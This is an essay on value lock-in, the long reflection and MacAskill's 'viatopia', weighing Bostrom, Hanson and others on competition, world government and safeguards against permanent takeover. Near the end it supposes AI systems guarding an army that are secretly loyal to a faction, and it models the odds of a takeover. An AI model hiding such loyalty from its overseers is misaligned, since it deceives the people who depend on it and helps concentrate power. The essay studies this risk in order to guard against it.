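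Great wealth might make people more generous, since most selfish wants are easier to satisfy than a wish to do as much good as possible. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

They have more hope for trade, which could work even if only a minority aims at the good. Suppose most people want Common-sense utopia and a small group are total utilitarians. The majority could keep the Milky Way, and the minority could have the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. Both groups would get almost everything they want. A bargain would be much harder if both groups had linear views and each wanted to fill the same galaxies with something the other thought worthless. Threats could also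 undo the benefits of trade, for instance if one group extorted resources by threatening to create suffering that another group cares about.

This suggests that it matters how much of the universe a permanent Common-sense utopia's rules cover. Total utilitarians lose one part in 20 billion if the rules cover only the Milky Way, but nearly everything if the rules forbid anyone to settle anywhere else, and the majority gains almost nothing from such a ban. A permanent right to one's own way of life can therefore be compatible with other people's hopes for the rest of the universe. But people have to agree to this division while those who care about the other galaxies still have some power, so a lock-in by a small group would be especially likely to prevent it.

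MacAskill's changing estimates show how uncertain the value of the future is. In 2022 he thought its expected value, given survival, was below 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent after considering arguments like these, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after further analysis.

### The same society, open and fixed

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) had already objected to Bostrom's emphasis on preventing catastrophe, because many other kinds of action may also affect humanity's long-term potential. MacAskill and Assadi quote Bostrom's reply that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, reaching Common-sense utopia is almost as good as reaching the best future, because its people will keep improving it.

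That can be true only if they can still change it. A Common-sense utopia that has made itself permanent will never get closer to the best possible society, so people who share Bostrom's optimism have a strong reason to keep a good society open. A happy society may therefore be worth far more if it can still change than if it can't, even if its citizens' lives today are the same either way.

How much better the best feasible future is than a happy society depends on the theory of value. In one of their illustrations, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the best feasible future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on a bounded one. Suppose that a society at common-sense utopia will either reach the best feasible future or destroy itself if it stays open. On the unbounded view, it should stay open if its chance of success is above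 0.01 per cent, but on the bounded view only if that chance is above 80 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, staying open has a thousand times the expected value of locking in common-sense utopia on the unbounded view, but only an eighth of it on the bounded view.

Someone who finds both views equally plausible might average the two values of Common-sense utopia, which gives about 0.4, and stay open if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. But averaging assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on both views. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this assumption has a strange consequence. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone averaging this way should have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices between familiar options.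 Other ways of comparing the views favour the unbounded one.

The ability to change doesn't guarantee improvement either. The people of Common-sense utopia are happy, so they may never look for what they are missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that goods just within reach tend to look like nearly everything we need, until we get them and want more. People deciding whether to make such a society permanent would therefore probably overestimate how close it was to the best possible.

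### Doubts about scoring futures against the best

All these figures assume that every future has a value that is some fraction of the best one's. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views don't allow this. If a world of quiet contemplation is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a world of adventure, the two can't be placed on a single scale. The philosopher Philippa Foot went further in 1985 and questioned whether the idea of a "best state of affairs" makes sense as a standard for morality as a whole, outside particular virtues such as benevolence.

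Amartya Sen had a more practical objection to judging societies against an ideal. He observed that knowing Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help us compare the heights of two others. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus added that a nearby improvement may take us further from the ideal, and that we know much less about societies very different from our own than about similar ones. Someone who aims for the best future might therefore give up a large and fairly certain improvement for a goal they have misunderstood.

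Fractions can also mislead by making very good things look worthless. Common-sense utopia scores only one in 10²², but its hundred billion people would have lives as rich as those described, and their happiness would be just as real even though other galaxies are empty.

These objections weaken the claim that a permanent Common-sense utopia would be a catastrophe, but they don't show that its permanence is harmless. Comparing available options, as Sen does, is enough to show how it might do harm. Suppose the citizens later found a way to treat artificial minds better without making anyone else worse off. They could see that this was an improvement without knowing what the best feasible future looked like. If the permanent arrangements ruled it out, the citizens would have lost something, whatever happened to the other 10²² stars.

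## Competition that no one controls

People lose something when they cannot improve their society, but they may be unable to improve an open society either. If nobody can choose or correct the course of change, whatever spreads fastest will determine the future, whether or not it is good. This is probably the best reason to make a decent society permanent while someone still can.

Nick Bostrom described how it might happen in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People enjoy music, jokes and games partly because these tastes once helped their ancestors leave descendants, but nothing guarantees that they will keep helping. In one of his scenarios, people have copied their minds onto computers, and the copies compete for work. A copy finds it cheaper to hire a specialised arithmetic program than to do its own accounts. Later it also outsources its language skills, and then the decisions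 about its own life. Bundles of standard components eventually outcompete anything that resembles a human mind. If the components are not conscious, this hugely productive economy contains nobody whose welfare matters.

In Bostrom's other scenario the workers are still conscious but have no leisure, because those who stop to dance or talk lose out to those who work at repetitive tasks without a break. *ems evolve* (2017), a blog post that argues against this kind of fear, calls Bostrom's paper the most serious description of it and says his caution makes him hard to disagree with.

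A group whose resources grow slightly faster than everyone else's can eventually own almost everything, if its advantage lasts. Suppose that people who spend some of their income on art and friendship own 99 per cent of the world's resources, and people who reinvest everything own 1 per cent. If the ratio of the second group's resources to the first's grows by 1 per cent a year, the two shares will have swapped after about 920 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the swap takes about 9,200 years. The first group may still get richer while total resources are growing, but once they stop growing, its shrinking share leaves it with less.

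Bostrom's remedy is to change the incentives. A tax on the second group that cancelled its extra 1 per cent would keep the shares as they are. But the tax has to apply everywhere, or the fastest-growing group will move somewhere untaxed. He therefore considers a *singleton*, a single authority at the highest level that nobody can challenge. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a set of norms that everyone enforces effectively. He acknowledges that a singleton could also make oppression global and permanent.

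### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi asks what else could stop competition from deciding the future. He defines an evolutionary future as one that almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not it is bad. The definition excludes competition that people set up for a purpose, such as elections. His model is agriculture. Farmers fed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they tended to win territory from them, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased.

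He thinks competition could have permanent effects in two ways. If technology eventually stops changing, the practices that win at that stage may keep winning indefinitely. Or competition may change what the competitors want, so that when they gain control of the future, they use it to pursue goals they acquired by competing. The second possibility is a problem for anyone who hopes to wait and choose later, because different people may end up making the choice.

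Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels and survive, even though Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. He argues that this freedom may depend on unusual conditions. People today live far above subsistence, but population growth could use up the surplus once economies reach the limits of their resources. Technology has also changed so quickly that the institutions best suited to one stage have had no time to displace the others before the next stage began.

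His flow chart has three questions, and an evolutionary future follows if the answer to all of them is no.

1. *Is there a world government?* It could ban practices that bring an advantage but that almost nobody wants. National elites might gradually merge into one, or a country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to 95. But a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have covered only a small part of the time left to life on Earth.
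2. *Is there strong coordination without one?* In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot a day, with no outside authority to police them. States might one day do something similar with reliable lie detectors or jointly built robots that enforce treaties. Technology can also help cheats, though. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would have accepted objects with very little fissile material in them.
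3. *Does defence have a strong advantage over attack?* If so, people can keep a way of life that would lose in open competition, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans did until ships could reach them.

Multiplying the probabilities of the three noes, each conditional on the ones before it, gives what Assadi calls a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, give 29 per cent, before allowing for the chance that humanity dies out first. Assadi says that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs, but the confidence required is not extreme. Someone who gave each safeguard an 80 per cent chance of working, if the earlier ones had failed, would get a bound of 0.8 per cent.

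The figure is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the safeguards. Assadi presents this as a possible view but doesn't prove it. Selection might be too weak to matter, or might favour what most people want anyway. Even if the answer is yes, people may not choose well. A world government might never use its power to restrain competition, and Assadi leaves open whether anyone will know enough about long-run consequences to guide their choices.

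He also leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls the possible loss *value erosion*, and Assadi argues that it could amount to an existential catastrophe. The best possible future may be drastically better than a good one, and competition is unlikely to produce the best one. But almost any future is likely to fall short of the best, including one that a decent government chooses and makes permanent, so this argument does not show that an evolved future would be worse than the available alternatives.

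In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill also lists these three safeguards among the things that could make lock-in possible. So the safeguards that stop competition from deciding the future also make it easier for someone to lock it in. An option-preserving future needs enough control to restrain competition, and the people who hold that control must not use it to stop everyone else from choosing.

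### Why Hanson fears the remedy more

Robin Hanson doubts that anyone can hold that much control safely. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that MacAskill conflates two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world, or competition in a stable environment might gradually make the fittest values the most common without anyone being in charge.

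The distinction matters because keeping power divided guards against a takeover, whereas restraining competition requires somebody powerful enough to do it. MacAskill suggests, for instance, international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a firm from dominating its market. Hanson expects that a body strong enough to enforce such rules would make values converge much faster than competition would. He suspects that many people favour restraint because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose, though he thinks MacAskill is less sure which values are best.

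In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that, with enough further selection, our descendants will know that what they want is simply to have more descendants, and he admits that this must seem disturbing. Humans pursue a jumble of desires that served reproduction in past environments, but a creature that knew reproduction was the goal could pursue it better when conditions changed. Milder regulation would not prevent this, because under a world democracy that decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at winning influence over the government. Altruism would not prevent it either, because if building bridges for everyone leaves people with fewer descendants, later generations will contain fewer people inclined to do it.

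He can see no way out except a strong government over the whole civilisation that stops evolution or greatly slows it. He rejects this because he thinks the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. It would work only until the civilisation met aliens, and he thinks a society that stood still while the universe changed would risk rotting. *Will World Government Rot?*, another of his 2021 posts, proposes adding this danger to the known drawbacks of global governance. He allows that in some stable conditions pursuing descendants might also happen to serve other values, but he thinks such conditions would be hard to maintain.

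He later came to worry that there is too *little* selection. *Our Big Oops* argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into one dominant elite culture. Because peace and wealth now keep almost every culture alive, activists can push through changes that have little to do with what helps a society last. This change is also undirected, but it comes from drift rather than competition. More competition might correct the drift if the aim is a culture that survives, but it would not correct a mistake that helps a culture survive, such as a profitable form of slavery.

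### What an evolved future would have to be worth

Suppose the present arrangements are again worth 60, and that a government strong enough to stop evolution is equally likely to preserve them or to decay into something worth 10. Such a government is worth 35 on average. If evolved futures are worth less than that, people should try to create one, and otherwise they should put up with competition.

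Bostrom's case for control depends on assuming both that selection would discard most of what makes life good and that a controlling power would probably preserve it. If the beings that evolved had no experiences, a welfarist would value their future at 0, and even a mediocre government would be better. The case for control would be much weaker if they were conscious and merely strange to us.

Hanson's side has to assume either that evolved beings would have lives worth living or that control would destroy most of what it was meant to protect. Hanson says he got used to the idea of weird descendants long ago, but that isn't evidence of how well their lives would go. Still, a being whose only aim is to have descendants might enjoy its life. The history of agriculture gives some support to both sides. Adopting farming made life worse for early farmers, but, as Assadi observes, the world that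 grew out of such unchosen changes contains many good things.

Nobody knows whether consciousness helps or hinders competitors, so the worst scenario has the least evidence behind it. It deserves some weight because the loss would be almost total, but it is a weak reason to give anyone unlimited power now.

The arguments that an open history is better in itself give little support to an evolutionary future. Carter, Sen and Hurka value people's ability to choose, and in such a future nobody has much choice about where society is going. Wells might welcome the change, but he wanted progress, which competition doesn't guarantee.

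### How ten years can become permanent

Somebody may also close an open society. MacAskill thinks this could happen through what he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. The leaders of a world government could use ten years in power to secure another twenty, as the dictator did, then use those twenty to secure forty, and so on. They would need enough power at each stage to secure the next, but never a plan for permanent rule.

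Leaders can last far longer if each period of control they secure is twice as long as the one before. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each stage. If they renew their hold ten years at a time, they have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 440 years. If the periods start at ten years and double, 17 successes cover 1.3 million years, and the leaders have about a 17 per cent chance of achieving them all. If the risk of failure also halves at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5 and so on, they have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

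Death, successors and rivals usually prevented past rulers from doing this. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on technology removing those obstacles during the first few periods. If it does, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to rule indefinitely. He thinks it may already be possible to start the process. The American founders might turn out to have started it, if the United States leads the development of superintelligent AI and builds their ideals into lasting institutions.

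Entrenchment can grow in scope as well as duration. MacAskill's short essay *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (Forethought, 2025) describes a group that at first secures only its own position and later fixes particular laws or values. Even a world that agreed only on some minimal norms might move step by step towards fixing much more. MacAskill also hopes that good delays could lead to longer ones. For example, the country leading in AI might pause development for a month, find that it needed longer to think, and pause again. But outsiders may struggle to tell whether a government keeps extending a pause to reflect or to prolong its own rule. Hanson sees this danger in giving anyone the power to hold competition back.

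MacAskill expects people to try to lock in their values because they have tried so often before. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. This shows that victors can permanently remove an alternative, but it is poor evidence that they can rule for ever, because the papacy did not keep its medieval power.

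### Why waiting may mean that somebody else decides

In the earlier example, a society could lock in a future worth 60 or wait, learn and expect 80, leaving aside the risk of disaster. Now suppose there is a probability *t* that, while it waits, some faction permanently imposes arrangements worth only 10. Waiting is worth 80 − 70*t*, which is more than 60 only if *t* is below about 29 per cent. If the faction's arrangements would be worth −100, *t* has to be below about 11 per cent. If the society would merely drift while it waited, with an average outcome of 60, any risk of a bad lock-in makes waiting worse than acting now.

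Over a long enough time, *t* may be close to 1. If an unprotected open society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. People who refuse to lock in good values would then be choosing a period of openness followed by whatever the winner prefers. The modest historical evidence that secure societies correct their moral errors matters less if the winner does not have to listen to anyone.

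This is the background to MacAskill's remark that refusing to lock in one's values "might seem morally reckless", since a liberal society that leaves everything open risks a fascist takeover one day. He adds that a fascist could say the same about the risk of communism or liberal democracy.

### An argument that every faction can use

The fascist's use of the argument does not make it invalid, just as people are still entitled to defend themselves even though aggressors also claim self-defence. But a court can examine a claim of self-defence afterwards, whereas nobody can overrule a faction that has made its power permanent. The technology will not give the deserving side an advantage either, because according to *AGI and Lock-in*, AGI-based institutions could faithfully serve a wide variety of values.

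We can see what happens when everyone follows the argument by imagining two factions. Each gives a score of 100 to a future that fixes its own values, 70 to an open future, and 0 to a future that fixes the other's values. If both try to fix their values, each has an even chance of winning, but the struggle cuts the winner's score by a fifth, to 80, so each expects 40. The table shows what one faction can expect, first if a lone attempt always succeeds and then if safeguards defeat it half the time. A faction whose lone attempt fails scores 0, and the other keeps its open society.

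| | Neither tries | Only this faction tries | Only the other tries | Both try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 70 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Safeguards work half the time | 70 | 50 | 35 | 40 |

Without safeguards, each faction does better by attempting a permanent takeover, whatever the other does. Both therefore try, and each has an expected value of 40, although both would have preferred the open society. With safeguards, a faction should refrain if it trusts the other to refrain, but should still try if it doesn't. If a lone attempt succeeded less than about 43 per cent of the time, refraining would be better in either case. The argument for locking in good values first is therefore strongest where nothing else protects an open society, and people can weaken that argument by making a permanent takeover harder for everyone, including themselves.

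A faction's confidence that its values are better than the others' is weak evidence that they are, since factions with worse values are probably at least as confident. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to end up as global dictators are also more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Suppose a quarter of the factions ready to act on the argument would create something worth 60 and the rest something worth 10. The average result would be 22.5, even before counting the damage from the struggle.

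Better evidence would have to come from outside the group. Such evidence exists for a permanent ban on slavery, since the facts and the testimony of enslaved people support it no matter who proposes it, but not for one faction's complete set of values. If a worse faction were about to win and no safeguard could stop it, a group with decent values might still be right to act first. It should then lock in only what is needed to keep that faction out, because the threat is no reason to settle everything else.

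## The long reflection and viatopia: making only openness secure

A group with decent values that has to act before a worse faction does could lock in only the rules people need to keep choosing. MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted one plan of this kind, the *long reflection*, and MacAskill has since proposed a more general one, *viatopia*. In a passage quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he admits that such plans involve a *lock-in paradox*: people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

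### Ten thousand years to think

The forum post *What is existential security* describes the three phases of Ord's strategy for humanity in *The Precipice*. People first reach *existential security*, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. They then work out what is of value, during the long reflection. They pursue humanity's potential, for example by settling other stars, only after this reflection. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) quotes proposed lengths for the reflection ranging from centuries to millions of years.

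In interviews that MichaelA collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. He compares them to someone who thinks about their values before committing to a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection is proportionally the same as seven hours in an eighty-year life.

MacAskill wants people to fix as little as possible before the long reflection, including their method of moral philosophy. Society would commit only to things that help on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more time. He thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. AI systems might supply arguments, but people would still make the judgements, at least for a long time. If the reflection doesn't end in agreement, MacAskill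 suggests that civilisation could compromise, with one part devoted to art and flourishing as we know them and other parts to pure bliss.

In his interview *Will MacAskill*, Patel asked whether such a long delay would be dangerous if moral change is a random walk and present values are a lucky draw. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't generally a random walk, because good arguments also influence what people believe, though he called them "a weak force".

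If good arguments push a society only weakly towards better values, that is a reason to reflect for a very long time. Suppose that in each 25-year generation, a society's moral outlook moves about one unit at random and good arguments push it a tenth of a unit towards better values. After *n* generations, the pushes add up to 0.1*n*, while the random movements typically add up to √*n*. The chance that the society holds better values than it started with is about 58 per cent after a century, 84 per cent after 2,500 years and 98 per cent after 10,000. But if conformity or fashion instead pushes the society just as hard towards worse values, it has a 98 per cent chance of holding worse values after 10,000 years of reflection.

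So the case for a long delay depends on how it would affect the quality of argument. In *The Precipice*, Ord observes that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, but that it matters more where people debate rigorously. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, and therefore doubts that it will in future. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that people may seek the truth less well without competition and outside constraints, since the world ordinarily rewards those who use information rationally. It gives the example of Japan, which shut out the world for a long period and, as far as the essay's author knows, made no great advance in that time. The essay also mentions the possible reply that people learn to master the physical world through competition but learn nothing about morality from it. That seems half right. Competition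 doesn't reveal what is good, but people who never have to live with the consequences of their moral theories may be slow to notice the flaws in those theories.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) uses the word for a society that has not reached its final form but is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The name means roughly "by way of this place". Similarly, people lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they know to climb to higher ground and look around. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia.

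MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. *Utopianism* means working out the ideal society and aiming for it. He thinks its record is bad, since most utopias proposed since Plato look dystopian to us. *Protopianism*, the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for what Karl Popper called *piecemeal engineering*, means solving the most urgent problems one by one without aiming for a destination. MacAskill sees much to admire in this but thinks it gives too little help when many huge problems arrive together, for example in deciding whether to speed up AI development to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. The difference between protopianism and viatopia may be smaller than he suggests, because a piecemeal reformer can also count the loss of future options as an urgent problem.

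To describe a viatopia without describing its destination, MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, who used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. *Societal primary goods* are things that would benefit a society whatever future its people are aiming for. MacAskill suggests:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
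- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk.

A rich, peaceful and technologically advanced dictatorship could have all of these, so whether a society counts as a viatopia depends mostly on further conditions. A wide variety of futures should remain possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, and collective decisions should help people achieve what they value. The whole structure should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. MacAskill presents all this as a provisional illustration of what a viatopia might look like.

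The definition doesn't help much in recognising a viatopia, because it identifies a society by where it is heading. If near-best futures are as rare as *No Easy Eutopia* claims, a society on track for one has already avoided most of the ways things could go wrong. Founding it could then be a lock-in event under the 2023 definition, because a well-informed observer would now consider tyranny or stagnation unlikely. It would still be open which near-best future people reach.

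### Openness without a destination

Some defenders of openness don't want society to be on track for anything. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel praised what she called dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition". She contrasted it with a regulated, engineered world that values stability and control. When another writer complained that nobody was at the wheel of the global economy, Postrel asked whom we would really want there.

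Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, applies Postrel's distinction to proposals for controlling AI. She dislikes calls for a "theory of victory" because people focused on one end state tend to favour whatever concentrates enough power to reach it. She also objects to Bostrom's idea that civilisation may need constant worldwide surveillance in case someone invents a technology that could destroy it. But she accepts that dynamism is no use to people who are dead or powerless, and she argues that a future must include human agency to count as dynamic, a condition she thinks Postrel left unstated. A vibrant economy run by machines, with humans pushed aside, would not qualify. Her version of dynamism therefore excludes the competition without control that Bostrom feared.

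Even this position needs something durable. Toner reproduces Postrel's list of five features of good rules. These rules let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways, protect criticism and competition, and provide a framework within which people can create narrower, competing frameworks. They also permit commitments that are "credible, understandable, enduring, and enforceable". Somebody has to enforce those commitments and decide how long they may last. If people can bind themselves and their successors for a million years, they can use contracts to lock in the future.

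Robert Nozick gave openness a different structure in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that no single community would be best for everyone, so the ideal is a framework in which people can found, join and leave very different communities. A community may be as strict as its members will accept, provided it doesn't force its way of life on outsiders.

This framework relies mostly on the right to leave, which has limits. The right does little for a child who has never heard of anywhere else, and people also need somewhere to go. If one community has already claimed every galaxy within reach, people in other communities can't use their right to leave.

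Nozick and MacAskill would disagree about a world in which nearly everybody freely joins a community where people have stopped asking how to live. Nozick's framework would have succeeded, but MacAskill's viatopia would have failed because nothing would be steering the world towards a near-best future. This seems to be the main disagreement between those who want people to be free to choose and those who also want them to choose well. The option-value argument gives MacAskill some support, since options raise expected value only if somebody uses them well. But a society that tries to make sure its members keep reflecting needs more power over them than one that merely lets them leave.

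### What particular measures keep open, and what they cost

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) gives practical suggestions for keeping options open. He describes most of them briefly and expects many to turn out misguided.

*Restrictions on claiming space resources.* Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Even within it, the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of it could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes MacAskill's related worry that the first settlers' laws could decide who gets access to other worlds far into the future. He suggests bans, a requirement of international approval, or rules that take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy growing to 1 per cent of the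 Earth's. New treaties could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system.

These measures leave open how people should divide the universe and what they should do with it. Even on a linear axiology, a delay loses little value, provided that it ends. The more serious risk is that a state outside the treaty could take everything while the others wait, so an effective ban needs somebody able to stop such a state. If settlement required unanimous approval, any one power could also block it forever, which total utilitarians would regard as the loss of nearly everything.

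Reauthorisation clauses would make major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renewed them, for example after 20 years. Forethought's essay also suggests counting time by the amount of computation done. This could matter a great deal if some minds run on computers, because 20 years would feel like 2,000 to a mind that thinks a hundred times as fast as ours.

MacAskill's example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. He thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A clause of this kind lets people correct a bad rule without having to win a campaign for repeal, which was Jefferson's point.

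Madison's objection, that people may let a good law lapse and have nothing to put in its place, still applies. MacAskill recommends temporary rules especially for questions nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights to give AI systems. If those systems have interests that matter, a right that expires every 20 years gives them little security, particularly if the people voting on its renewal would benefit from letting it lapse.

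Slowing the development of AI would delay many irreversible decisions at once and give people time to understand them. But a country that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. MacAskill hopes that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly and can watch each other will learn to cooperate. He also argues that a certain 80 per cent share of very large gains is much better than an 80 per cent chance of getting them all.

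That is true for anyone who values extra resources less the more they have. For someone with a linear axiology, the two are worth the same, leaving aside what the contest might destroy. So the people with the most ambitious plans for the universe have the least reason to accept the deal. Several of MacAskill's ways of slowing down also rely on one country or project having a large lead. He acknowledges a strong risk that this leaves a single, extremely powerful body in charge, so he prefers versions in which many companies or countries share power.

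### Who guards the openness?

Hanson thinks the long reflection needs a far stronger authority than its supporters realise. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that preventing a few specific dangers, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, takes only limited coordination. But many small local choices are correlated, and within a few decades they add up to broad changes that are extremely hard to reverse. To prevent *all* such changes for centuries, a world government would have to control most of what people do.

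In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker objects to the proposed order, in which people first become safe and then take irreversible decisions. To end the danger of nuclear war, they might need a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to create one is the sort of question the reflection is meant to consider. The same goes for enhancing human intelligence, or for extending lives so that people will see the results of their patience. *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the trade-offs between safety and keeping moral options open may be so pervasive that it makes no sense to treat the two as separate stages.

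Stocker considers the reply that the reflection could be very short. By one estimate, all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. But people would still have to get through the period before such a machine existed and then trust its answer, which MacAskill is unwilling to do.

These objections are convincing against a complete pause but much weaker against a limited one. Hanson himself allows that people might slow change in a few areas for limited times to think about especially important decisions. A temporary restriction on claiming other star systems fits that description, and it doesn't require anyone to stop inventing, trading or changing their customs on Earth.

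Even limited protections need guardians, and a guardian strong enough to stop every takeover could carry one out. Dividing the job helps if the guardians' failures are independent. Suppose three AI systems share control of an army, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to the same faction, and the faction needs two of them. Its chance of success is 2.8 per cent. If one company trained all three in the same way, they would probably all be loyal to the faction or all be honest, and the chance would be near 10 per cent. This supports MacAskill's suggestion that military AI should come from several providers, with several branches of government overseeing it.

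But if the 2.8 per cent risk returned every century, the arrangement would have only about a 6 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. So guardians who look very safe to the generation that appoints them may be much too risky for a long reflection.

Rivalry between states is another way to divide power. MacAskill uses the Hundred Schools of Thought as an example of an open culture, but Schliesser points out that historians also call that time the Warring States period. Schliesser thinks that the absence of an empire helps many values survive side by side, though he denies that keeping them requires permanent war. He complains that MacAskill ignores the institutions that might produce such pluralism in peacetime. MacAskill's later essays discuss institutions, but mostly as suggestions for others to develop. How to prevent both war and empire remains the hardest part of the plan.

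### A pause that nobody can end

Hanson also fears that a long delay would itself cause lock-in. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going for ever. Stocker raises a similar worry, asking why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

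Vetoes can make the reflection very hard to end, even when most powers want to end it. Suppose the world votes every century on whether to end it, and each of ten powers can block the proposal. If each power independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, a vote has a 35 per cent chance of ending the reflection. With a hundred powers, the chance falls to about 0.003 per cent. A hundred such votes over 10,000 years would then have only a 0.3 per cent chance of ending it, although about nine-tenths of the powers would favour ending it each time.

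With a reauthorisation clause, the restrictions would instead lapse unless renewed. If renewal needs every power's agreement, nobody can use a veto to prolong the restrictions, but one power that expects to win a race to the stars can end them for everybody. Renewal by a large majority avoids both extremes and seems the best of these arrangements, although it would leave some people living under restrictions they reject.

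In the forum discussion, one defender of the reflection replies that even an endless one would be better than human extinction caused by AI, or than values drifting under economic pressure. Hanson answers that he would prefer an unconstrained *age of em*, a world in which copies of human minds compete for work, to an eternal reflection, because he sees a great deal to value in such a world. Better forecasts would therefore not settle the whole disagreement. Another commenter argues that AI and copied minds will probably arrive within a century or two, so a reflection that takes many centuries may reach its conclusions too late for them to matter.

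### Are the rules of openness neutral?

If only a few rules are to be permanent, somebody has to choose them. Under the earlier test, a rule should be entrenched if people who dropped it could not later restore it by the same means. Free elections, free speech, the right to leave, and a ban on weapons that could kill everyone all qualify. A ban on designing people who cannot reconsider their values probably qualifies too, because such people would never ask to restore it.

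None of these is neutral in its effects. A party that regards competition for office as corrupt couldn't abolish it. A religious community that believes making its children incapable of doubt is the kindest thing it can do for them would have to leave them able to lose their faith.

An article in Prospect defends MacAskill's approach by distinguishing particular moral views from *meta-values*, the broad principles and dispositions that make moral progress possible. Society would encourage reason, reflection and empathy without committing to any one political, sexual or religious morality. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, thinks this misses how deeply people disagree. He argues that promoting open-minded and morally exploratory values differs from accepting entrenched pluralism, which requires tolerating people who are closed-minded and don't want to explore. He draws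 on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who held that the worst fate is being unable to avoid acting against one's conscience. Schliesser also objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without authorisation from living or future people.

MacAskill has a partial reply to the charge of legislating. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, he says that we should promote open-minded values if lock-in will happen anyway, but that openly removing the risk of lock-in would be even better. If everyone knew that nobody could fix the future's values, no group would feel it had to fix them before its rivals did. That gives rival factions a reason to accept safeguards against lock-in even if they agree about little else. But having a reason to accept the safeguards is not the same as consenting to them, and a group that wants its own values to win permanently, and expects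 to succeed, doesn't have that reason.

Schliesser's point about closed minds can improve the proposal. MacAskill's conditions for viatopia include cultivating people's *ability* to reflect on their values and their *motivation* to do so. A society may reasonably encourage reflection through its schools, and a later government can change them. Making that encouragement permanent would turn one view of the good life, on which people should keep examining their beliefs, into a rule that nobody could repeal. The permanent part of the proposal should protect only the ability. A community could then keep its faith unexamined for ten thousand years, provided its members were free to leave and its children were taught that they could. It might resent having to teach them this, but it would keep far more of its way of life than under a rival's permanent creed.

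### A smaller lock-in

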